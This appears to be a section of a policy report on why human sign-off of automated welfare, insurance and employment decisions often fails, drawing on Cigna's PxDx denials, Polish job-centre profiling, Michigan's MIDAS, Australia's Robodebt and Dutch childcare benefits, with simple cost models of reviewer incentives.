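A small model with invented numbers shows how effort and blame combine. As at the benefits agency, a flag is right with probability 0.4. Overriding a flag takes the caseworker 5 units of effort, and if the flag was right, someone always notices and she gets 100 units of blame. Approving it takes no effort. If the flag was wrong, the error comes to light with probability 0.05, and she then gets 100 units of blame.

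Her expected costs are:

- Overriding: 5 + (0.4 × 100) = 45
- Approving: 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3

She therefore signs, although the flag is probably wrong. Her expected loss from approving is 60 × *s*, where *s* is the probability that a wrong approval is discovered. This exceeds her expected loss from not approving only when *s* is above 75 per cent.

Even if finding the payslip makes her certain that the flag is wrong, she gains nothing by overriding it. Overriding now carries no risk of blame but still takes 5 units of effort, and approving has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, which is also 5.

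The table gives her costs under different rules, for an ordinary flag that is right with probability 0.4.

| Change to the rules | Cost of overriding | Cost of approving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 3 | Approve |
| Overriding takes no effort | 40 | 3 | Approve |
| Wrong overrides surface only 5% of the time, like wrong approvals | 7 | 3 | Approve |
| The same, and approving also takes 5 units of effort | 7 | 8 | Override |
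| The agency rechecks a random half of all decisions, and no other mistakes surface | 25 | 30 | Override |

Removing the paperwork does little by itself, because blame is the main deterrent to overriding. Rechecking decisions works better. If the agency finds both kinds of mistake at the same rate, reviewers are better off overriding once that rate passes 25 per cent, even though overriding still takes more effort. But rechecking a quarter of all files is expensive, and an agency that bought the system to save staff time may not want to do it.

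Many caseworkers also care whether a family can pay its rent, and some will reject a wrong flag whatever the consequences for themselves. Call workers in Allegheny County, for example, departed from some wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. The model can include this concern as an extra penalty to the caseworker for each wrongful suspension she signs, whether or not anybody finds out. For an ordinary flag, that penalty would have to exceed 70 units before she preferred to override. She would have to mind harming a stranger more than 70 per cent as much as she minds being blamed at work. Some people do, but an agency that relies on this has a safeguard that works only if staff act against their own interests many times a day.

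### Cigna's doctors

The American health insurer Cigna gave its doctors several of these incentives at once. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis, and an algorithm flags claims that do not match the list. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors met this requirement by signing refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

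Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

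The saving depended on this speed. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which passed through a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and that Cigna would have to hire many more doctors. In 2014, before Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, its officials estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a real review had cost even $200, refusing the test would have lost money.

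Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how fast she cleared PxDx cases. It estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. That figure only approximates the model's probability that a wrong approval surfaces, because patients with good claims may appeal more often than others, and some of them lose. Nick van Terheyden, for instance, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, and a patient who knew less medicine might well have paid the bill.

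Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that no patient went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It would not answer detailed questions about the figures. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for care that was useless or harmful. He may be right about many of them. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved. Its documents do not show how many of the refusals were wrong, but they are strong evidence that the doctors did not review the claims. A list can be medically sound even if nobody looks at the patient, but then the list has to justify the refusal by itself, because the doctor's signature adds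 nothing.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In a court filing quoted by InsuranceNewsNet (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*), Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of PxDx. It also argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using the algorithm to refuse claims.

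In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plain language of the insurance plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Taking the 1.2-second figure as true, the court added that the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm. California law allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity, and the court found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of that law too.

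Cigna won other parts of the motion. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had never handled their cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge also dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend them.

At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, records that Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that two of the original patients remained named plaintiffs. The parties were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

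### Poland's job centres

Staff in Poland's job centres approved almost every automated result, although nobody there profited from a wrong one as an insurer does. From 2014 the centres used software to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. The score determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which closed off most training and job programmes, and the few that remained open hardly existed in practice.

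The counsellor formally made the final decision and could change the profile. According to ministry figures, counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. They could accept the computer's result without justification. To change it, they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

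The counsellors had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. The ministry had added the profiling interviews to the counsellors' work without giving the job centres more staff.

The ministry's training materials also portrayed the unemployed as likely to lie to get services they were not entitled to, and advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from them. Counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Overrides therefore existed partly to catch claimants who fooled the software, so a higher override rate would not necessarily have meant better protection for claimants.

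Profiling ended because of a defect in the legislation. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister regulate how profiling worked. As AlgorithmWatch explains, the Human Rights Commissioner had objected that parliament let the government decide what personal data the tool could use, when this should have been set out in an act. The Tribunal let the provision stay in force for another twelve months. It did not hold that the counsellors' approval was too weak a safeguard, and it found that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. But it notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the law on how job centres assigned profiles.

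The government could have written the rules into an act but chose to abolish profiling instead. The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the statement of reasons for the bill, cites the ruling and a 2016 survey of 327 job centres. Nearly 45 per cent of the centres said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80 per cent wanted the rules changed. Flaszyńska (2020) also attributes the withdrawal of profiling after five years mainly to the ruling and the survey. Staff had accepted more than 99 per cent of the profiling results, though they evidently had a low opinion of the tool.

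### What an override rate can and cannot prove

A low override rate can result from careful review of a very accurate system or from rubber-stamping, that is, routinely approving results without examining the case. The 0.58 per cent rate therefore does not prove that Polish counsellors were rubber-stamping. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs and override six, a rate of 0.6 per cent. In one office, only those six were wrong, so the staff caught every error. In the other, 300 were wrong and the staff missed 294.

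The Polish figure also leaves out decisions that counsellors made before the software calculated anything. One question was what made it hard for the person to find work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's difficulty as "too much competition". Others asked about health problems until they found an answer that fitted. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score would otherwise have been. A counsellor who shapes the answers this way has already used her judgment and has no need to override the result, so she appears in the statistics as agreeing with the computer.

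A single national percentage could hide differences in local practice. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others staff treated the score as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person.

The ministry's figures also show that 49.3 per cent of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Many of them therefore knew how to override the software and were prepared to do it, but this is weak evidence of how often they reviewed a case properly. A counsellor who had 234 people to profile and changed 0.58 per cent of the results would change one or two of them, so she could be counted in the 49.3 per cent after approving more than 200 profiles without reviewing them.

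Someone independent could get better evidence by taking a random sample of the results that staff approved, reopening the files and counting the mistakes. A sample of 100 approvals would contain no mistakes in the example's careful office and about 30 in the careless one. Appeals are a poor substitute because most people do not appeal, and in Poland people could not appeal separately against a profile.

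An agency could also directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to their queue and cancelling any approvals before they take effect. Spatola similarly recommends that agencies test whether staff still detect a model's failures after long exposure to it. Records of how long each review took, whether the reviewer opened the file, and whether anyone changed the inputs before the final score would help explain the results. So would a trial in which some offices stopped requiring reviewers to justify overrides. If overrides rose sharply in those offices, and an independent check found most of the additional ones correct, the requirement had been discouraging valid objections.

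Sometimes time records alone can show that reviewers approved decisions without reviewing them. Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so we do not need the override rate to judge Cigna's case. A Polish interview of four or five minutes is harder to judge, because it is too short for a serious assessment of somebody's prospects but long enough for an experienced counsellor to notice an absurd result. Without a check of the approved profiles, the evidence shows only that counsellors had little time and good reason to accept the computer's result.

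### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who signs for these reasons may still be held responsible for the result. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang described the human reviewer as a "liability sponge", and Elish also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little control over what happened takes the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

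A signature makes it easy to shift blame onto the reviewer. When van Terheyden received his refusal, he suspected that the medical director who signed it had taken little care with his case. He was right, but he did not know about the list, the batches or the scorecards, which her employer had designed. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, complains that companies expect reviewers to take responsibility for decisions without giving them any power. His example is the content moderator on a social network, who sees only the posts that the system selects, works through a checklist that the company wrote, and is under pressure to go faster. Green objects to the same shifting of blame in government oversight policies.

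A system that reduces 10,000 files to 500 saves a great deal of work even if caseworkers read all 500 carefully. Clyde therefore goes too far when he argues that a company with enough staff to review decisions faithfully would not need automation. His argument does fit Cigna, where the saving came from skipping the review.

Being a "crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, does not excuse everyone who signs. A Polish counsellor with five minutes for an interview and a supervisor watching for changes could not do much better. But a doctor who approves 50 refusals in ten seconds knows that she has not examined the patients' records, and she signs a letter that suggests she has. She is less to blame because she did not design the arrangement and may lose her job if she refuses to take part, but she is still partly responsible.

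Harsher penalties would be an unfair way to make reviewers careful. In the model, a wrong approval surfaces only 5 per cent of the time, so the penalty for it would have to rise from 100 units to 1,500 before overriding became the better choice for the reviewer. Of every twenty reviewers who made the same mistake, one would then suffer a ruinous penalty, while the other nineteen and the managers who set the targets would suffer none. Raising the chance that mistakes surface would be fairer, and managers are the ones who can do that, by paying for rechecks. The patients in California are accordingly suing Cigna and not the doctors who signed the refusals.

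## Vulnerable people and decisions about welfare

An agency that does not recheck its own decisions relies on the people affected to report mistakes. The argument for sign-off assumes, as its third premise, that they can get an error corrected before it does serious harm. This premise is hardest to believe in welfare, where the people who most need a benefit often have the least money, time and energy to dispute a decision.

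### What makes a claimant vulnerable

A person is vulnerable to a decision if she depends on what it could take away, has little reserve to live on without it, and would find the decision difficult to challenge. This definition is more exact than that of officials, who often use "vulnerable" as a polite word for poor, old or ill. She depends on a benefit if she can't meet a basic need without it. Her reserve is whatever savings, credit or help from relatives she could use instead. A challenge may be difficult because she is ill, reads poorly or has no internet connection, or because the decision letter gives no reasons.

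People can meet one condition without the others. A retired man who lives on his state pension but has £20,000 in the bank can manage for months if his pension is suspended by mistake. A student with no savings who loses a discount on bus fares can still afford food. A former benefits adviser may need her payment by Friday, but she knows who to ring and what to send. Vulnerability is a matter of degree and is greatest when all three conditions hold.

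A claimant's savings can be measured by how many days they would last. Suppose she has no other income, spends £30 a day and has saved £210, so she can wait a week. If an appeal takes eight weeks, she would need £1,680 to wait for the result. Even if she were certain to win, her money would run out seven weeks before then.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives similar reasons why automated mistakes do more harm in welfare than elsewhere in government. Losing a payment immediately puts a household's budget at risk. Learning the rules, gathering documents and correcting errors are harder for people with less education, confidence or experience dealing with officials. Automation also lets an agency make the same mistake about many people before anyone stops it.

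Being vulnerable is different from belonging to a group that discrimination law protects, such as an ethnic minority. A surgeon from a minority may face prejudice, but a mistake about her child benefit will not leave her hungry. An agency that finds its system equally inaccurate for every ethnic group has some evidence that it does not discriminate, but the system's mistakes may still be ruining people with no savings in all of those groups.

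Unequal power is also different from vulnerability. A tax office has far more power than a millionaire it audits, but the millionaire can hire an accountant and wait for the outcome.

### Mistakes nobody reports

In the earlier example, caseworkers at a benefits agency catch 30 per cent of the wrong flags but still suspend 210 people by mistake, along with 200 correctly. Suppose 10 per cent of the 210 appeal and all win. The agency then corrects 21 errors. The other 189 are silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that nobody reports.

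Staff have signed 410 suspensions, and 51 per cent of them were wrong. Because only 21 were overturned on appeal, the error rate seems to the agency to be about 5 per cent. A caseworker who hears about her lost appeals learns of one mistake in ten, and if a separate team handles appeals, she may not learn of any.

The errors that come to light are also a misleading sample. Suppose half of the 210 are vulnerable, and the other half appeal much more often.

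| Wrongly suspended people | Number | Share who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vulnerable | 105 | 18% | 19 | 86 |
| More vulnerable | 105 | 2% | 2 | 103 |
| All | 210 | 10% | 21 | 189 |

An agency that judged its system by appeals would conclude that the system rarely fails vulnerable people, even though it fails them exactly as often as other claimants. The agency could also improve its apparent record by making appeals harder, because mistakes aren't counted when claimants give up.

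### Michigan's fraud findings

MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007, according to GovTech. The state later reopened its fraud findings from that period and counted the errors that had gone unnoticed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

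Appeals had settled 4,955 of the cases, about 7 per cent. In the other 62,784, people had not appealed. After pressure from a member of Congress and others, the agency reviewed those cases and reversed roughly 44,000 fraud findings that would otherwise have stood.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices inadequate in 2014, so accused people could not appeal in time. Their silence was therefore not a sign that they accepted the accusation.

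The completed review also allows a fairer comparison between MIDAS alone and MIDAS with staff. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state looked at 22,427 cases in that review and found no fraud in 20,965. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is smaller than the one between 93 and 44, but investigators would still have had to catch at least 86 per cent of the false accusations for their checks alone to explain it, so they had probably received different cases from the start. They still took part in nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

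According to the agency, in most of the fraud findings it reversed, people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. Michigan was still wrong to accuse them of fraud, which requires intent and carried an added penalty. Wage records can show that someone was overpaid, but not whether she lied or misread a form. An investigator could at least have tried to find out by asking her.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons halfway through the review of the cases that involved staff. By then it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. The shares below come from its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the last column is inferred from them.

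| Reason for reversal | Share | Approximate cases | Could a more careful investigator have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 | Only by rejecting the agency's method |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% | 1,030 | Yes, by contacting her sooner |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Yes, by reopening the file |
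| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 | Probably |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 | Unclear |

Averaging quarterly earnings across weeks caused most of the errors. Someone who earned $6,000 in April and then lost her job would seem to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she claimed benefit. An investigator who applied this method correctly would have confirmed the false accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it as proof that a claimant had worked. The figures probably overstate how many of the accused were innocent, because the agency reversed averaged findings when employers didn't supply weekly wages, as often happened. But an agency that can't show which weeks a person worked should not accuse her of fraud.

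Better review would therefore have prevented perhaps a quarter of these reversals, and preventing most of the rest would have required a change of method. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. But Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that a lawyer was receiving calls every day about similar problems. One woman affected, whom the state had cleared of fraud, said it was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a disputed debt. People accused of fraud through MIDAS waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan.

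### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia automated a similar mistake on a larger scale. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces the account of the Robodebt scheme by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared the income claimants declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. It picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each one, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

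Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It removed most of the officer's work. A letter told the claimant to explain the discrepancy on a website. If she did not reply, or if she confirmed the employer's total, the system usually spread her income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. The system recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which her share of that income was more than she could earn without losing benefit. It then raised a debt, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty.

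Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, then claims benefit for the next 13 while she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$175 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$2,275 in total. With the penalty, she gets a bill for about A$2,500, though she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

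To avoid paying the bill, she had to prove what she had earned up to five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be calculated by averaging. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The Commission had no doubt that some people who owed nothing paid anyway because, for practical or psychological reasons, they could not prove it.

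The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". He was half right, since an officer working in the old way would have asked the student's employer which weeks she worked, and the debt would have disappeared. But in the manual version of Robodebt that the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the employer's figure when a claimant did not answer. The department later had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and averaging continued. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the scheme's later versions carried out more than 928,000 reviews from early 2017 onwards, compared with about 220,000 before.

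A caseworker who checked the student's bill would have found the division correct, because the fault was in the rule that income should be averaged. Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earns each fortnight, and the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. Human sign-off could have helped only if the reviewer had been free to reject averaging and had looked for the student's real earnings, but the scheme was meant to avoid that work.

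Appeals did not expose the rule either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned, but the department corrected only those claimants' cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not learn from them. Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the scheme complied with the law. His 2017 report said that it raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited the report against their critics. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the Commissioner, who found the failure of these checks as "disheartening" as the dishonesty inside government.

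The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court. Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, up to eleven years after the pilots, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September the government announced a law to stop the payments from counting as income in benefit assessments. Without such a law, the compensation could have reduced claimants' current benefits.

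### Dutch childcare benefits, and a register without error rates

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments from them. A risk model helped choose which applications staff would check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as one of the indicators. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

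The demands were ruinous because the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who could not document a small part of her childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share, she might owe all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

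More careful caseworkers might have cleared parents whose papers were in order, and they could have questioned a selection that picked out foreigners. But they would still have had to demand the €10,000 from a parent with a genuine gap of €500, however well they understood why the model had chosen her file. A fairer choice of files would not have helped her either, because she needed a proportionate rule. The nationality indicator was wrong for a different reason, since it would have been discriminatory even if every parent it picked out had been rich.

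Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the scandal, on why legal and political checks tend to fail in such cases. The causes include secrecy about how systems work, political enthusiasm for strict welfare conditions, complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid. Most of these would also make it harder for a vulnerable person to challenge a decision.

Dutch public bodies now publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* studied one municipality's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims. Avola applies rules that programmers have written from the welfare laws and legal experts have checked. It does not learn from past cases, so it is easier to inspect than a risk model. But the researchers found from the municipality's assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights that nobody tracked its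 error rate. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

That may be true, but the municipality has no good way of knowing. Each complaint goes to the claimant's caseworker, and the researchers suspect that nobody compares complaints to look for a pattern. If a programmer had misread a clause about part-time work, ten caseworkers might each receive one complaint and treat it as a one-off. The researchers worked with only eight participants, and their accounts of how Avola could fail are hypothetical. They found no evidence that it had violated anyone's rights, and they think the thin answers probably reflect a shortage of staff and expertise. Still, a high-risk benefits tool was in use in 2026 without the figures that could reveal unnoticed errors.

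### Why agencies automate, and what claimants may want

Agencies had reasons for buying these systems. STPP explains that Michigan's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3 per cent in the recession, and that by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Officials said MIDAS saved money, streamlined claims and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Australian officials had found hundreds of thousands of income discrepancies but could check only 20,000 a year. They expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

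Backlogs harm vulnerable people too. A claimant with enough money for one week suffers as much from waiting two months for a decision as from a wrong refusal that takes two months to overturn. Consistency also has some value. In Poland's job centres, an unemployed person's chance of getting help depended partly on which counsellor she met. A tool like Avola should at least treat identical claims identically.

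The promise to recover large sums is weaker. The Royal Commission pointed out that the 20,000 files officers already checked each year were the most suspicious, and had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining discrepancies were more numerous but worth less, and many were not overpayments. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, SBS News reports. Much of that is money returned to people who never owed it, or debts the government should never have claimed, so it is not a pure loss, but it means that most of the expected savings did not exist.

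Consistency also helps only if the rule is correct. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on part-time earnings will harm the people whose files she handles, but a colleague may notice. If the software contains that error, every claimant with part-time earnings gets the same wrong result, so comparing their cases will not reveal it.

Claimants might also object to being given special protection. It is insulting to be told that you are too fragile for a system that everyone else uses, and a file marked "vulnerable" may wait in a specialist team's queue while other people get their money the same day. Some claimants would also rather use a website than explain their debts to a stranger. The DWP's tool that searches claimants' messages for signs of danger supports this objection. It is meant to get staff to people in trouble sooner, and an agency that refused to use it out of concern for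 vulnerable people would not be helping them.

The objection succeeds against protections that take choices away from claimants or make them wait, but it has little force against protections that restrict the agency. For example, the agency does not insult a claimant by reading her payslips before stopping her money. This report also defines vulnerability by a person's situation rather than her competence, so a judge with no savings who is in hospital when the letter arrives may be vulnerable for a month.

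Vulnerable people are hard to identify in advance. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that Australia's benefits agency record anything likely to affect a person's capacity to deal with checks on her payments, and talk to her before removing such a note from her file. The government accepted this but warned that disclosure is mostly voluntary, so the agency can't always know. People have good reasons to keep quiet about an illness or a violent partner. An agency that carefully reviewed only the files with notes would miss many of the people it meant to protect. For a benefit that most recipients live on, it is safer to assume that any of them may be vulnerable.

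### Letting a system grant but not refuse

Letting a system approve claims but never refuse them is one way to keep the speed without the danger. The system would pay the clear cases at once and send everything else to a caseworker. Carney's list of reforms that legal scholars have proposed since Robodebt includes the second part of this idea, human oversight of adverse decisions.

The two kinds of decision should be treated differently because a wrongful refusal or suspension usually does more harm than a wrongful payment, which costs only the agency. A wrongful refusal is also harder to find because the claimant may never report it, whereas the agency can look for wrongful payments in its own records.

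Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 new applications and spends half an hour on each, or 5,000 hours in all. If the system grants 8,000 of them, caseworkers have 2,000 left. If the agency keeps all its staff, caseworkers can spend two and a half hours on each remaining application, enough to ring the applicant and read what she sends. If it cuts staff by four-fifths, each remaining application still gets half an hour, and only people with simple claims gain.

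People with complicated claims are more likely to be vulnerable. They have irregular earnings, several employers, missing documents or no fixed address, so a system that grants only clear cases will tend to leave them waiting. The caseworker also knows that the system did not approve their claims. If she treats this as a reason for suspicion, the system has in effect recommended a refusal. The agency should therefore set a deadline for deciding claims the system does not approve, and make a provisional payment if it misses the deadline.

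A wrongful grant can also hurt the recipient if the agency later wants the money back. Suppose 2 per cent of the 8,000 automatic grants are wrong, and each pays £100 a week for 20 weeks before anyone notices. The agency has then overpaid 160 people by £2,000 each, and most of them will have spent it. Recovering the money would have the same effect as refusing their claims, but months late. Robodebt and MIDAS were both systems for reclaiming benefits that an agency had already paid.

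An honest claimant would be safe only if the agency bore the cost of its own mistakes, which here would be £320,000. The 4,000 staff hours saved are worth £100,000 at £25 an hour, so the agency would lose money unless staff would have made most of the same mistakes or the agency found them sooner. If random checks found them after four weeks, the cost would fall to £64,000. Fraudsters would also learn what a clear case looks like, so the agency would need to check identities and limit how much it paid automatically.

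The word "refuse" needs a wide definition as well. A suspension, a reduction, a debt and a grant of £200 to someone entitled to £300 all leave a claimant without money she may need. An agency that required human review only for outright refusals could still do most of the damage automatically. The rule does not work for every public service. When a council has one flat and thirty applicants, granting it to one family means refusing the other twenty-nine.

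Australia did roughly the opposite on 26 October 2026, when it restored the power to cancel payments to people who do not meet requirements such as compulsory activities. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a statement by welfare groups, says the government had paused these penalties because the responsible department had not administered the law correctly. In one year before the pause, the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) objects that the restored rules allow cancellation without human oversight. That is a campaigning group's description, but the earlier penalties did go badly wrong. The government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation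 for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

A rule against automated refusals would require a person to sign off on each cancellation, but that would not make the cancellation lawful if the department had misread the law. Staff involvement in the manual version of Robodebt did not make averaging lawful either. An invitation to apply for compensation does not help people who have moved, are too ill to deal with it or do not open letters from the agency, so the most vulnerable are again the least likely to benefit.

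The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. If cancellations were paused in the same way, a claimant with £210 in savings could wait eight weeks for an answer. The pause would not help the nine in ten claimants in the earlier example who never appeal. To protect them, someone has to reach each claimant and hear her side before the money stops.

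## Unequal power over credit applicants and asylum seekers

Hearing from a claimant before stopping her benefits helps her only if the agency has some reason to act on what she says. A bank that ignores a good objection may lose the customer, but a benefits claimant has no other agency to go to. This inequality of power also affects people who are not vulnerable, since wealthy taxpayers can't choose a different tax office either.

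### Four questions about power

How much power a decider has over an affected person depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can she go elsewhere for what she needs?
2. Can she see the basis of the decision?
3. Can she contest it before someone independent of the decider?
4. Can she make a bad decision cost the decider anything?

A driver whose insurer doubles her premium can usually compare prices, ask for the reason, complain to an ombudsman and switch insurers. A prisoner who is refused a family visit may have none of these options. Most people are somewhere in between, and having one option can make up for lacking another. A shopper needn't know how a supermarket sets the price of bread if she can buy it across the road. A taxpayer can't go elsewhere, but she can check the tax office's arithmetic and challenge it at a tribunal.

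Lost customers, damages, legal fees and bad publicity give decision-makers a reason to avoid mistakes. Australia's benefits department could continue Robodebt after losing appeals because each loss cost it only the debt in that case.

If the decider hires a careful reviewer to approve every decision, fewer decisions will be wrong, which matters a great deal. But the applicant still can't go elsewhere, and she sees the reviewer's reasons only if the decider releases them. The reviewer isn't independent, and the decider loses no more from a bad decision than before. When the reviewer makes a mistake, the applicant depends on the decider's goodwill as much as she did without a reviewer.

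People who work for the stronger party can still be impartial. The state pays judges, and they often rule against it. But a ministry that loses a case can't dismiss the judge or set her targets, whereas Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) also focuses on the affected person. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean taking a big, often irreversible decision in full awareness of the life one is giving up. She contrasts it with drifting, in which a person ends up in a new life through inertia or because a procedure led her there. Ji worries that AI systems can preserve the appearance of opting while people drift. Researchers who study human oversight mostly ask whether the judge or caseworker using a system still exercises sound judgment. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the affected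 person can still "understand, question, and reshape" the decision.

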